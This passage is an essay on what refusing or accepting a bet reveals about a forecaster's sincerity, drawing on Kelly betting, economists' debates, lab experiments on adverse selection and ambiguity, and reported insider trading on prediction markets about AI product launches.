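Someone can comply with "bet or update" by betting a dollar. The AI researcher Abram Demski thought this was too easy, and in *Kelly Bet or Update?* he proposed that people either bet the amount the Kelly formula recommends or update.

The Kelly formula gives the share of your betting money to stake if you want it to grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. If p is your probability of winning and q is the probability implied by the odds, the share is (p − q)/(1 − q). It is zero when p equals q and rises in a straight line to 100% when you are certain to win. For Alice at even odds, the share is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so she should stake $6,000 if she has $10,000 to bet with. A $100 stake would be right for somebody with the same money who thought the chance of an on-time release was 50.5%.

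Demski complained that people who believe in betting on their beliefs tend to bet as little as possible, as a symbolic act. On the strong version of his proposal, if you bet less than the formula recommends, you must either admit that your probability isn't what you said or explain why the formula doesn't fit your attitude to money. He warned that this might be going too far, and still found it too risky to bet his own savings this way. As a milder alternative, he suggested setting aside perhaps $100, betting it by the formula and never topping it up.

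Many investors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as a quarter. Demski first argued that doubts about your own probabilities couldn't justify this. Liam Donovan, a reader, pointed out that they can if you deal with the doubts by averaging your probability with the market's. Staking a fraction k of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as staking the full amount on a probability of

kp + (1 − k)q.

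If Alice stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, she risks 15% of her money, which is the full Kelly amount for someone who thinks the chance of winning is 57.5%. Demski agreed with the algebra. He concluded that people who bet this way have partly updated towards the market, whether they admit it or not, and should ask whether they really trust their own view only 25%.

This is awkward for people who refuse bets out of general modesty. If Alice gives Ben's odds as much weight as her own forecast, she acts as if the chance were 65% and still stakes 30% of her money. Her modesty makes the bet smaller, but she would refuse it only if she gave her own forecast no weight.

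A small stake reveals less about the bettor's beliefs than Demski's strong version implies. The formula treats p as fixed while the stake grows, but a larger offer from Ben should make Alice more suspicious, as the election bet showed. Commenters also pointed out that the formula assumes simultaneous bets are independent. So an onlooker who sees Alice bet $100 shouldn't conclude that she puts the probability at 50.5%.

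### Why Caplan and Hanson distrust refusals

Caplan credits Hanson with changing his mind about betting. On Econlib in 2016, Caplan wrote that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks people who don't are knaves. He called intellectuals who won't bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". In his 2021 post, he still held that if you refuse to bet at all, "deep down, you know that you don't know what you're talking about".

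On Econlib (2007), Caplan explained how this might work. Someone tells him they are sure a Democrat will win in 2008. He offers to bet at 100:1, and they refuse but say they'll bet at even odds. Caplan thinks people enjoy seeing themselves as oracles, which costs them nothing until somebody offers a bet. Then being wrong becomes more expensive, and they become more rational. On this account, the speaker wasn't exactly lying. They lower their probability when they hear the offer, as "bet or update" requires, but because mistakes now cost money, not because they have learned anything from the other person.

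Caplan also considered some innocent explanations for refusing a bet, such as that people might be bargaining for better odds or might think only even bets are fair. He answered that holding out for even odds usually means no bet takes place. Someone who is 99% sure should prefer betting at 5:1 to not betting, since risking $50 to win $10 would still earn them $9.40 on average.

Caplan left out adverse selection, but two of his readers raised it. One wrote that options dealers quickly back away from contracts that pay out only in unlikely cases, because customers who want a lot of them tend to have inside information. Another made a similar point about bets in general. A third thought Caplan had misunderstood the word "sure", which in conversation can mean anything above about 75%. Someone who is 75% confident has good reason to accept even odds and refuse 100:1, so the refusal may show only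 that they used the word loosely.

Hanson's argument is more about what people in a group should expect from each other. In his Overcoming Bias post *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, he wrote that, all else equal, people who believe something more strongly are willing to bet more on it. If listeners gave extra respect to claims backed by an offer to bet, people would make fewer insincere claims. In his 1990 paper, he imagined a world in which academics have to "put up or shut up" by making at least a token bet on their claims.

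But Hanson also asked why so few groups work like this, and his answer was that offering a bet can make you look bad. An offer can look like a declaration of conflict, or like boasting that you have money to lose. It can suggest that you care too much about a topic others are discussing for fun, or that you want personal gain from a conversation meant to benefit the listeners. If he is right, many people who believe what they say will avoid bets to avoid giving these impressions. He admitted it was suspicious that he hadn't thought this through earlier, and he blamed his advocacy of betting.

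### Why an honest person might refuse a good bet

The economist Noah Smith supports pressing people to bet on their economic theories, but he argued in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that a single bet may reveal nothing about the bettor's beliefs. He had bet the economist Brad DeLong that US inflation would go above 5% by July 2015, and DeLong had given him 50-to-1 odds. Anyone who knew only about this bet would think that Smith put the chance of high inflation at 2% or more. But he had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving him 25-to-1 odds. If inflation went above 5%, Smith would win 50 pizza dinners and owe 25, and if it didn't, he would lose one and win one, so he couldn't lose overall, whatever he believed.

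Smith's point about bets that people accept also applies to refusals. Whether a bet suits someone depends on everything else they own. Suppose Alice will lose her job if the release is late. She might refuse to bet on an on-time release, even though she expects to win, because losing would cost her money when she could least afford it.

If she thinks an on-time release is 80% likely, hedging is a good reason to refuse a $100 bet at even odds only if a dollar would be worth more than four times as much to her after a late release as after an on-time one. That might be true of somebody about to miss a rent payment, but it won't be true of most tenured professors. If she had to risk $70 to win $30, a ratio of about 1.7 would be enough, so hedging is a much better excuse when the odds are only slightly favorable.

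Tabarrok replied in *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, that Smith's trick is hard to repeat because many bets are on questions that no one else is betting on. He had once bet Caplan about how an expert would answer a particular question, and he could hardly have found someone else to take the opposite side.

Caplan's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* attacked the theory behind the argument. He wrote that normal people don't manage their money as one big portfolio. They keep decisions in separate mental compartments, so when asked to bet on inflation, they think about inflation. He added that if even Smith had needed months to learn portfolio theory, it made no sense to assume that everyone else follows it. He concluded that a normal person who refuses to bet is "shifty as a weasel", not clever as a fox.

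I think Caplan is right that few people turn down a $100 bet because of their other investments, but that isn't enough to show that someone who refuses is a weasel. People who don't think like portfolio managers may not think like gamblers either. The economist Scott Sumner gave himself as an example on Econlib in December 2024. He said he usually agreed with Caplan's side of his bets and thought many of them were easy wins, but he doesn't want to make such bets himself. If he loses he feels bad, and if he wins $50 from a friend he feels bad for the friend. With a stranger, he knows that he would pay if he lost but can't be sure that the stranger would, which tilts the bet against him. For a large bet, he would want to consult his wife.

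Before the 2024 US election, Sumner wrote that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning. As he recalled, betting markets put the chance at 60 to 65% at the time. At a price in the middle of that range, a $100 bet would have had an expected profit of $20 by his own estimate. He says the money wasn't worth the trouble of learning how the markets worked and opening an account. That is a believable reason for passing up $20, but it doesn't explain why he stuck to 75% when he thinks market prices are basically impossible to beat.

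Some of Caplan's readers are impatient with excuses of this kind. One argued under the 2016 post that if you aren't confident enough to risk a tiny part of your own wealth, you shouldn't be confident enough to support policies that restrict other people's freedom. This argument has some force when a speaker claims near-certainty. But Sumner can decline a bet and stay at home watching old Japanese films, as he says he prefers, whereas a government has to act on uncertain forecasts, since even doing nothing is a policy.

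### What an onlooker should conclude

Suppose Alice refuses a bet on her 80% forecast, and you want to know whether she was sincere, meaning that she believed 80% when she said it. Your estimate, before the refusal, of the chance that she was sincere happens to be 80% too. By Bayes' rule, how much the refusal should change that estimate depends on how often sincere people refuse such offers compared with insincere people.

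Say the offer came from an employee of the developer, who also wrote the terms. Sincere people refuse offers like this 70% of the time, and insincere people refuse them 95% of the time. The chance that Alice was sincere is now

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.56/0.75 = 75%.

You have learned almost nothing. Suppose instead that the offer was fair, with a small stake, clear terms, good odds for her and an offerer who had no special knowledge. Sincere people refuse such an offer only 20% of the time, while insincere people refuse it 90% of the time. The chance that she was sincere then falls from 80% to 0.16/0.34, or 47%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

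| Offer | Sincere people who refuse | Insincere people who refuse | Chance she is sincere if she refuses | Chance she is sincere if she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an employee who wrote the terms | 70% | 95% | 75% | 96% |
| Small, clear and generous, from someone with no edge | 20% | 90% | 47% | 97% |

The last column supports half of Tabarrok's claim. Accepting is strong evidence of sincerity in both rows, because insincere people rarely accept. But refusing isn't necessarily strong evidence of insincerity, since most sincere people in the first row also refuse.

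Which row applies also depends on how Alice saw the offer. If you know that Ben has no inside information but she has good reason to think he does, the first row applies, even though the bet would have been good for her.

Caplan's 2021 claim was about people who refuse to bet *at all*, but a string of refusals can be only slightly stronger evidence of insincerity than one, because someone who dislikes betting will refuse every time. Suppose 15% of sincere people never bet and the rest refuse a fair offer 6% of the time, while 80% of insincere people never bet and the rest refuse half the time. If there is initially an 80% chance that Alice is sincere, one refusal lowers it to about 47%. Further refusals mostly show again that she doesn't bet, so they can't lower it below about 43%. If each refusal were independent of the others, five would lower it to 0.2%. Caplan's claim therefore depends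 on how many people like Sumner there are.

### Reasons and counter-offers

You can learn more from what Alice does after she refuses. If she says only that Ben may know something, anyone could give that reason, including people who never believed their own forecast. Her reason is more convincing if she also lowers her forecast in public, which an insincere pundit who wants to sound confident would be reluctant to do. If she keeps saying 80%, it is fair to ask what she thinks Ben might know.

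A counter-offer is harder to fake. Alice could say that she won't bet with an employee of the developer, but that she'll risk $70 to win $30 against the first person who doesn't work in the industry. If she doesn't believe her forecast, someone could accept and hold her to a bet she thinks is bad. If 40% of sincere refusers made such a counter-offer and only 5% of insincere ones did, hearing one would multiply the odds that the refuser is sincere by eight.

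| Offer she refused | After the refusal | If she makes a counter-offer | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an employee who wrote the terms | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| Small, clear and generous, from someone with no edge | 47% | 88% | 36% |

With these numbers, a good counter-offer more than makes up for refusing even a fair bet. But it counts only if somebody could realistically accept it. If Alice asks for odds that no sensible person would give her, or insists on terms that nobody can check, an insincere person could make the same counter-offer at no risk.

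## Do people refuse bets for this reason?

An onlooker judging Alice's refusal needs to know how often sincere people turn down such offers, and whether they do so because they suspect the other side knows more. Economists have tested this with laboratory games in which each player has some private information and a careful player would refuse to bet. In most of these experiments, people accepted bets that should have made them suspicious.

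### A bet over four states

Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, ran one of these games with 74 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each pair faced one of four equally likely states, and each player learned only partial information about which one it was. If both chose to bet, they earned the points shown in the table, with each point worth one cent. If either refused, they played a different game in which each player earned 36 points on average.

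| State | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | What player 1 learns | What player 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 | A or B | A |
| B | 7 | 63 | A or B | B or C |
| C | 55 | 15 | C or D | B or C |
| D | 19 | 51 | C or D | D |

Suppose you are player 1 and learn that the state is A or B. The bet pays you 67 in A and 7 in B, an average of 37, so it looks slightly better than refusing. But in A your opponent knows she would get only 3, so she refuses. The bet can go ahead only in B, where you get 7, so you should refuse.

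If player 2 expects you to work this out, she should refuse when she learns that the state is B or C, because you would bet only in C, where she gets 15. You should then also refuse when you learn that the state is C or D, because she would bet only in D, where you get 19. As with Alice and Ben's five reports, players who follow this reasoning to the end never bet.

Most participants in the experiment understood the payoffs. When player 2 knew that the state was A, where a bet would lose, she bet only 5.5% of the time, and when she knew it was D she bet 96.7% of the time. Participants had more trouble when the right answer depended on what the other player knew. When player 2 knew only that the state was B or C, she bet about 45% of the time.

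But the 45% figure overstates how gullible they were. Many people playing as player 1 also bet when they should have refused, so betting on B or C cost player 2 less than a cent on average. Player 2 therefore had very little reason to change, and betting died out only slowly over 25 rounds with changing partners.

Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat had run the game earlier, with only about 2.4 US cents at stake in each decision, and reported the results in a 2001 working paper. According to Rogers and colleagues, around 20% of the players who were certain to lose in the early rounds of that experiment bet anyway, and around 20% of those who were certain to win refused. Rogers and colleagues raised the stakes and gave people who refused another game to play, in case some had been betting for the excitement. Both obvious mistakes fell to about 5% or less, and people bet less often from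 the start. Some of the betting in the earlier experiment was therefore probably due to inattention. Even the higher stakes, though, were tiny compared with Ben's $100.

A simpler version by Isabelle Brocas and colleagues has three states. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that people bet about half the time in games of this kind, although careful players never would. But the payoffs in the survey's example make that figure hard to interpret. Anyone who passes gets 10, while two players who always bet would average 16.7 and 11.7. Both would do better than if they had reasoned correctly, which can't happen in a real bet between two people. The game with four states is a cleaner test because each bet lowers the pair's total from 72 points to 70.

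### Stopping after a step or two

One explanation for these results is that people reason about each other but stop after a few steps. In what economists call a level-k model, a level-1 player assumes that the other player bets at random, a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. In the four-state game:

- At level 1, player 1 always bets, because both of her possible averages are 37. Player 2 bets unless she knows that the state is A.
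- At level 2, player 1 realizes that player 2 will refuse in state A, so she refuses at A or B. She still bets at C or D.
- At level 3, player 2 realizes this and refuses at B or C.
- At level 4, player 1 refuses at C or D too.

As noted in the survey, the lower levels match cases in Milgrom and Stokey's paper. Alice was at level 1 when she naively looked only at her own hint, and at level 2 when she asked what she could learn from a naive Ben's acceptance.

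Brocas and colleagues found groups of participants who behaved like level-1, level-2 and level-3 players, and a fourth group whose choices seemed irrational. Because different reasoning can lead to the same bet, the researchers also hid the payoffs on the screen and recorded which ones each person looked up. These records supported the idea that people were reasoning in steps.

Rogers and colleagues compared this kind of explanation, based on limited steps of reasoning, with a simpler one in which people make random mistakes, but fewer when a mistake would lose them more. The limited-steps model came close to the observed behavior in states A and D, but predicted too little betting by player 1 at A or B and too much at C or D. The random-mistakes model predicted player 1's bets well, but it predicted that player 2 would bet 12.9% of the time when she was certain to lose, more than twice the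 observed rate. A combination of the two models fitted best.

Carelessly accepting a bet is also less risky than many other careless decisions. If Alice accepts a terrible bet and Ben refuses it, she loses nothing. *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (Søvik, 2009) compared two versions of a betting game that called for very similar reasoning. Only one version let players rule out each bad choice because it was worse whatever the other player did. People behaved differently in the two versions, so how far they reason may depend on whether a mistake always leaves them worse off.

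Limited reasoning can't explain all of the betting. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) studied games in which betting reduces the total amount of money. People often made losing bets, even where someone with limited reasoning and a dislike of losses should have refused.

### Missing what acceptance means

In 1985 William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published a task in which only one side has private information, as in Akerlof's used-car market. You bid for a company that is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every whole number equally likely. Only the owner knows this value, and the company is always worth 50% more to you than to its owner.

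If you bid 60, you lose 15 on average when the owner accepts. He accepts only if the company is worth less than 60 to him, and such companies are worth about 30 to their owners and 45 to you. If you ignored this, you would expect a profit of 15, because the company is worth 50 to its owner on average and so 75 to you. For any bid x above zero, the company is worth about 3x/4 to you if he accepts, so you lose x/4 on average. The best bid is therefore zero, even though the company is always worth more to you than to him.

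People who play this game often bid between 50 and 75, as if they were splitting the expected gain from a sale without considering what the owner knows. Alice would make the same mistake if she multiplied her original 80% by the stakes without asking when Ben would offer the bet.

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin described this mistake in a 2005 theory called cursed equilibrium. A cursed player knows how often other people accept but neglects, partly or completely, how their decisions depend on what they privately know. Suppose Alice knows that half of employees in Ben's position would offer her a bet. If she is fully cursed, she treats his offer as if he had tossed a coin to decide whether to make it. A level-1 player in the betting game neglects the same information because she thinks her opponent really does choose at random.

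Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, tested this with a simple exchange. Two people each own an object, and only one of the objects is valuable. Each gets a private hint about which one it is. They can swap if both agree, and each then pays a fee.

An example with invented numbers shows why they should refuse. Suppose the valuable object is worth $20 more than the other, the fee is $5, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Your hint points to the other person's object. On that evidence alone, swapping gains you $8 on average before the fee and $3 after it. But the other person wants to swap only if their hint points to your object. The two hints then cancel out, so each object is equally likely to be the valuable one, and swapping loses you the $5 fee on average.

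You would want to swap only if you put the chance that the other object is the valuable one at 62.5% or more. The correct estimate is 50%, while the estimate based on your own hint alone is 70%. A partly cursed person's estimate is a weighted average of the two, so they agree to swap if the 70% estimate gets at least 62.5% of the weight. Magnani and Oprea calculated the same threshold for the main version of their experiment.

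In that version, 66% of participants agreed to trade. Magnani and Oprea also asked participants what they would do for each possible combination of both people's hints, so that they didn't have to infer anything from the other person's willingness to trade. The researchers used these answers to identify cases where participants could neither miss such an inference nor go wrong by relying too heavily on their own hint. In those cases, only 10% to 20% agreed to trade.

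Magnani and Oprea estimate that between 33% and 54% of participants ignored what the other person's willingness to trade implied. About 33% made noisy decisions, and between 14% and 32% gave too much weight to their own hint. Many made more than one of these errors, and correcting just one would have reduced trade very little. If that holds outside the laboratory, advising people to think about why someone is offering a bet may often not be enough.

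### Is the problem other people?

Cursed players don't seem to trade mainly because they have a low opinion of their opponents. If Alice thought Ben was too foolish to use his information, she would be right to learn nothing from his offer. But when Magnani and Oprea left out the participants who thought their partners unintelligent, the results hardly changed. People who scored higher on standard cognitive tests traded more, which suggests that some of them could have worked out the right answer but didn't put in the effort.

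Gary Charness and Dan Levin tested the same idea in 2009 by replacing the owner in the takeover task with a computer that followed the same rule. People still bid too much. Charness and Levin concluded that theories about misjudging other people don't explain the mistake. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* disputes this because those theories were never meant for problems that involve no other people, and it calls for a broader theory that covers both kinds of problem. But the computer results suggest that people would struggle with the takeover task even if they understood their opponents perfectly, because they have trouble working out when a deal will go through and then considering only those cases.

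In Magnani and Oprea's main experiment, participants received their hints without having to earn them. In another version, the quality of each person's hint depended on their score in an IQ test, and participants traded more. Magnani and Oprea think people paid more attention to evidence they had produced themselves, as the increase wasn't explained by people who overrated themselves compared with their partners. If they are right, somebody who has spent a month building a forecast may be especially likely to overlook what an offer implies.

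Prices don't solve the problem either. In Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), *No trade*, one of two people owned an asset worth the same amount to both, and its value depended on what each privately knew. Neither should have expected to gain from a sale, but they traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on how they set the price and how the asset's value was determined. In a 2007 draft with slightly lower figures, Carrillo and Palfrey reported that buyers usually gained at the sellers' expense and that cursed beliefs explained only some of the results.

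Long experience can greatly reduce these unprofitable trades, as Angrisani and colleagues found in a 2008 laboratory market cited by Magnani and Oprea. Few people get that much experience with public bets, which may take years to settle.

The same error seems to affect people outside the laboratory. Film studios usually show new releases to critics first, and a studio that doesn't probably expects bad reviews. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films and found that skipping the critics raised US box-office revenue by 10% to 30%, compared with films of similar quality. According to the survey, fans later gave these films lower ratings, which suggests they had expected something better and had inferred too little from the missing reviews. A public forecaster's audience has a similar problem when interpreting a refusal to bet.

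However, most of these games probably make people look worse at this than they would be with a real bet, because both players decide at the same time and each has to imagine the other accepting. Magnani and Oprea point to other experiments in which people drew better conclusions from someone's choice after they had seen it. Alice can see Ben offering to bet $100, so she may find it easier to wonder why.

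### Ellsberg's urns

People in these games are too willing to bet, but they are too cautious in an experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn also contains 100 balls, each red or black, but you don't know how many there are of each color. You choose an urn and a color, draw a ball from that urn, and win $100 if the ball is the color you chose.

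Most people don't care which color they bet on but strictly prefer the first urn. No single set of probabilities can justify this. If you think one color is more common in the second urn, you should bet on that color from that urn. If you have no idea which is more common, you can toss a coin to choose the color, which gives you a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Economists call the preference for the first urn ambiguity aversion or uncertainty aversion.

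Morris wants to explain reluctance to bet by hidden information, but concedes that this doesn't work for Ellsberg's experiment. Suspicion would explain your reluctance if somebody who had looked inside the second urn offered to sell you a bet on red, since you could infer that there probably aren't many red balls. In the experiment, however, you see all the available bets and choose the color yourself. Even if the experimenter knows what is in the urn, you can't infer anything about its contents from the bets on offer, and the experimenter can't steer you to the losing side.

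Morris suggests that people are following a rule of thumb. In ordinary life, somebody who invites you to bet on something you don't understand often does understand it, so reluctance is sensible. People may stay reluctant even in the rare cases where nobody can take advantage of them. Morris compares this rule to the mental shortcuts that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s, which work well in most situations but cause mistakes in unusual ones.

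Tversky and Craig Fox reported in 1995 that people shun unclear bets mainly when something reminds them of a clearer bet or of somebody who knows more, an effect they called comparative ignorance. People who see only Ellsberg's second urn discount it much less than people who see both urns. The effect fits Morris's suggestion reasonably well, because a reminder that other people know more should trigger a habit of suspicion. If Fox and Tversky are right, an offer from an AI developer's employee will put people off partly because it makes them feel ignorant, even if they never work out what the employee might know.

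Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in typical versions of Ellsberg's experiment, somebody else knows what is in the urn with unclear odds. When Chen removed that advantage but left the odds unclear, participants preferred the unclear bet. This supports Morris's view that people dislike being the less informed side more than they dislike unclear odds. But a fixed habit of suspicion should have persisted after the advantage was gone, and suspicion alone can't explain why participants preferred the unclear urn. They seem to have been more sensitive to who knew what than Morris's explanation requires.

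### What moved Alice?

These two sets of results are compatible. In the betting games, everyone has some private evidence, and people concentrate on their own. With Ellsberg's urns, people are very aware that they have no evidence about the second urn. A person could therefore accept a bad bet on a subject they have studied and refuse a good one on a subject they haven't, without thinking about the other side's information in either case.

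So adverse selection can justify a refusal without having caused it. Alice is right to refuse the bet from Ben, the employee, even if she refuses only because she feels uneasy. But the same unease might make her refuse the well-read outsider, whose bet was worth $33 to her after she had allowed for what he might know. If she then explained that he might have inside information, she would be giving a respectable reason that had played little part in her decision.

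Habit can also explain why someone refuses a bet but keeps the same forecast, which looked inconsistent earlier. If Alice refuses Ben's bet because of what he may know about the release, she has to lower her 80% forecast. But if she refuses only because she is uneasy, she may never have considered what his offer implies about the release, so it doesn't occur to her to change her forecast. An onlooker who hears her repeat it has found a mistake in her reasoning, but she may still believe the 80%.

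Sincere people also refuse bets out of habit, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of insincerity. The earlier example of a small, clear and generous offer assumed that only 20% of sincere people would refuse it, so Alice's refusal left a 47% chance that she was sincere. If unease about unclear bets raises that share to 50%, the chance rises to 69%. We can't get the right figure for a public bet from the experiments, because they mostly involved small sums and nobody's reputation was at risk.

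*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* quotes a 1991 warning from Tversky and another psychologist, Chip Heath, that it may be impossible to infer people's beliefs from their bets if their willingness to bet depends on more than how likely they think an event is and how confident they are in that estimate. The warning also applies to bets people accept. People may exaggerate their chances of doing well at something because they enjoy thinking well of themselves or want others to, so a forecaster who accepts a bet on their own skill may be less confident than they look.

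Morris proposes looking at several decisions together to tell suspicion from a general dislike of uncertainty. Suppose Alice refuses to bet with an employee because he may have seen the schedule, with a professional forecaster because she may have better judgement, and with a stranger because he must have some reason for asking. Each excuse is plausible by itself. But if she needs a new theory each time about what the other person knows, she probably just dislikes betting on things she is unsure about.

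## How much more do insiders and professional forecasters know?

Even someone who refuses a bet out of dislike for betting may be right that the other side knows more. How likely that is depends a lot on the question. An AI company may set a launch date weeks before announcing it, but nobody there knows when AI will do most paid work.

### Release dates

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using company secrets on prediction markets, sites where people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. According to the Wired extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, announced the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. The case is good evidence that an insider traded on confidential information, but it doesn't show how much the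 information was worth.

Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had searched for suspicious bets on OpenAI on the prediction market Polymarket. It could do this because Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, under pseudonyms. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (accounts), based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Many were bets on when OpenAI would release products such as GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

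The Information described a smaller case in which a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them.

Nobody has shown that these trades came from insiders. A new account that makes one large bet and wins looks like an insider's, but some lucky outsiders' accounts will look the same, and people who search old trades for suspicious ones tend to notice the winners. Thirteen new wallets in 40 hours are harder to explain by luck, but one person could have owned several of them, or news of the launch could have leaked outside the company. Alice would lose to any of these people, whether or not they worked at OpenAI.

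In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, over bets on Google's own data. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*), he looked up figures in an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner and placed bets shortly afterwards. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million over seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reported that he had bet on which people would top Google's search rankings for the year. These allegations don't involve AI models, but a model's launch date is the same kind of information, because somebody at the company already knows it.

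Alice's bet is also about whether something will happen by a certain date, the form that most often attracts insiders. Nechepurenko (2026) reports in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* that 87.5% of documented insider cases take this form. But his inventory covers only 32 markets, 18 of them about American actions against Venezuela and Iran, so it is weak evidence about AI companies.

Alice may learn more from the timing of an offer than from its form. The 13 new wallets appeared in the last two days before the launch. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, the law professors Mitts and Ofir (2026) describe an account that first bet on an American strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance. The account made about $553,000. Launch plans change, so in January even an employee may not know whether his company will meet a March deadline. By the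 last week of March he probably knows, so Alice should be far more suspicious of an offer that arrives then.

### How common is informed trading?

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pair of wallet and market by the size of the bet, its profit, its timing and whether the trader bet on only one side. The 210,718 pairs they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in total, or roughly $680 each.

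Mitts and Ofir used profit as one criterion for flagging bets, so the flagged bets would have won more often than average even if nobody had a secret. They think their $143 million estimate is almost certainly too low, because they left out positions under $500 and couldn't catch people who kept their bets small on purpose. But it could also be too high as an estimate of what *insiders* made. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen". He also counts as informed the traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 presidential election, although they had better analysis, not leaked results.

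Nechepurenko summarizes another study, by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, that covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. They concluded that 3.14% of the accounts, about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. They identified 1,950 accounts, about one in 880, as possible users of non-public information. If Alice used that figure in the formula for adjusting for suspicion, an offer from a random Polymarket user would lower her forecast only from 80% to 79.8%, even if just one ignorant person in ten would have made the offer.

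But insiders don't spread their bets evenly over all markets. They go where they know the answer, so the average understates the danger on a launch date and overstates it on a question that nobody can know the answer to. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that markets with wider bid-ask spreads gave *more* accurate forecasts. Its explanation is that casual traders stay away from niche markets and leave them to specialists who know more. If that is right, Alice should be more careful with a question about an obscure AI product than with one that everybody is discussing. (Spreads may also be wide on questions whose answers are nearly certain, which would make those markets look accurate without any specialists.)

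She can't rely on the market price to warn her. Nechepurenko measures leakage by the share of a price's total movement that happens before the public hears the news. If a ticket starts at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the event and ends at $1, the score is 0.5. He started with 12,708 markets and could calculate a score for only 88. Many of the others were worded too vaguely for him to date the event, or had resolved "no", which meant the event hadn't happened. Only one of the 32 documented insider markets got a score. It was 0.012, so only 1.2% of the price movement came before the news.

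### What takers lose

On an exchange, a "maker" posts an offer to trade at a chosen price and a "taker" accepts it, much as in a bet between two people. Takers do worse than makers. The American Prospect cites a study of Kalshi, the main US-regulated prediction market, in which takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and makers gained the same amount. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) reports that profitable accounts on Polymarket tend to post offers, while losing accounts tend to accept them.

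This seems to show that offers are bad for the people who accept them, but inside information is probably not the main reason. *Who Aggregates Information?* cites a finding that insider trading is unlikely to explain the makers' returns. In its own sample, persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit when questions resolved and less than 9% from buying and selling before then. They made most of their money by holding contracts that won, rather than from the spread, as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer does.

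Many takers seem to lose because they pay too much for long shots. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) looked at over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found the same pattern on Polymarket. Buyers of long shots lost 20% to 22% if they held their contracts to the end, while buyers of favorites gained less than 1%. Anyone could avoid most of that loss by not buying long shots, without knowing who was selling them.

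A loss of 1.12% on a $100 bet is $1.12, far less than the $60 that Alice expected to make from Ben, so the Kalshi average didn't justify refusing him. It didn't justify accepting either, because sports account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law*. Few people know in advance who will win a football match, but dozens may know when an AI model will come out.

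### What the rules forbid

OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information reports that more companies are making sure their stock trading policies also cover these markets.

The platforms were slower to object. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, as saying that people "having an edge to the market is a good thing". Kalshi bans insider trading and has enforced the ban. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Kalshi had suspended an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000. He had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with what Kalshi called "near-perfect" success.

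The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, highlighted two of Kalshi's cases in an advisory in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. On March 31, its head of enforcement named insider trading on prediction markets as one of his five priorities, Greenberg Traurig's *Prediction Markets* reports. The first federal indictment followed on April 23. It charged an army sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

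Mitts and Ofir still see large gaps in US law. Most of these contracts probably aren't securities, so the usual rules on insider trading don't apply. The CFTC's rule lets people trade on information they obtained lawfully, as long as they don't deceive anyone. A bill in Congress would restrict federal officials and congressional staff, but not an engineer at an AI developer.

These rules affect who makes Alice an offer. The first example put an employee's chance of offering her the bet at 40% if the release had slipped and 5% if it hadn't. An employee who bets under his own name on his company's launch date could lose his job over $100. Suppose this risk lowers the 40% to 10% and leaves the 5% unchanged. After the offer, Alice's probability that the release is on time is then 67% instead of 33%, and she should take the bet. An anonymous account with a large stake should worry her more, because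 its owner is harder to trace and has more to gain.

### Models that the public can't use

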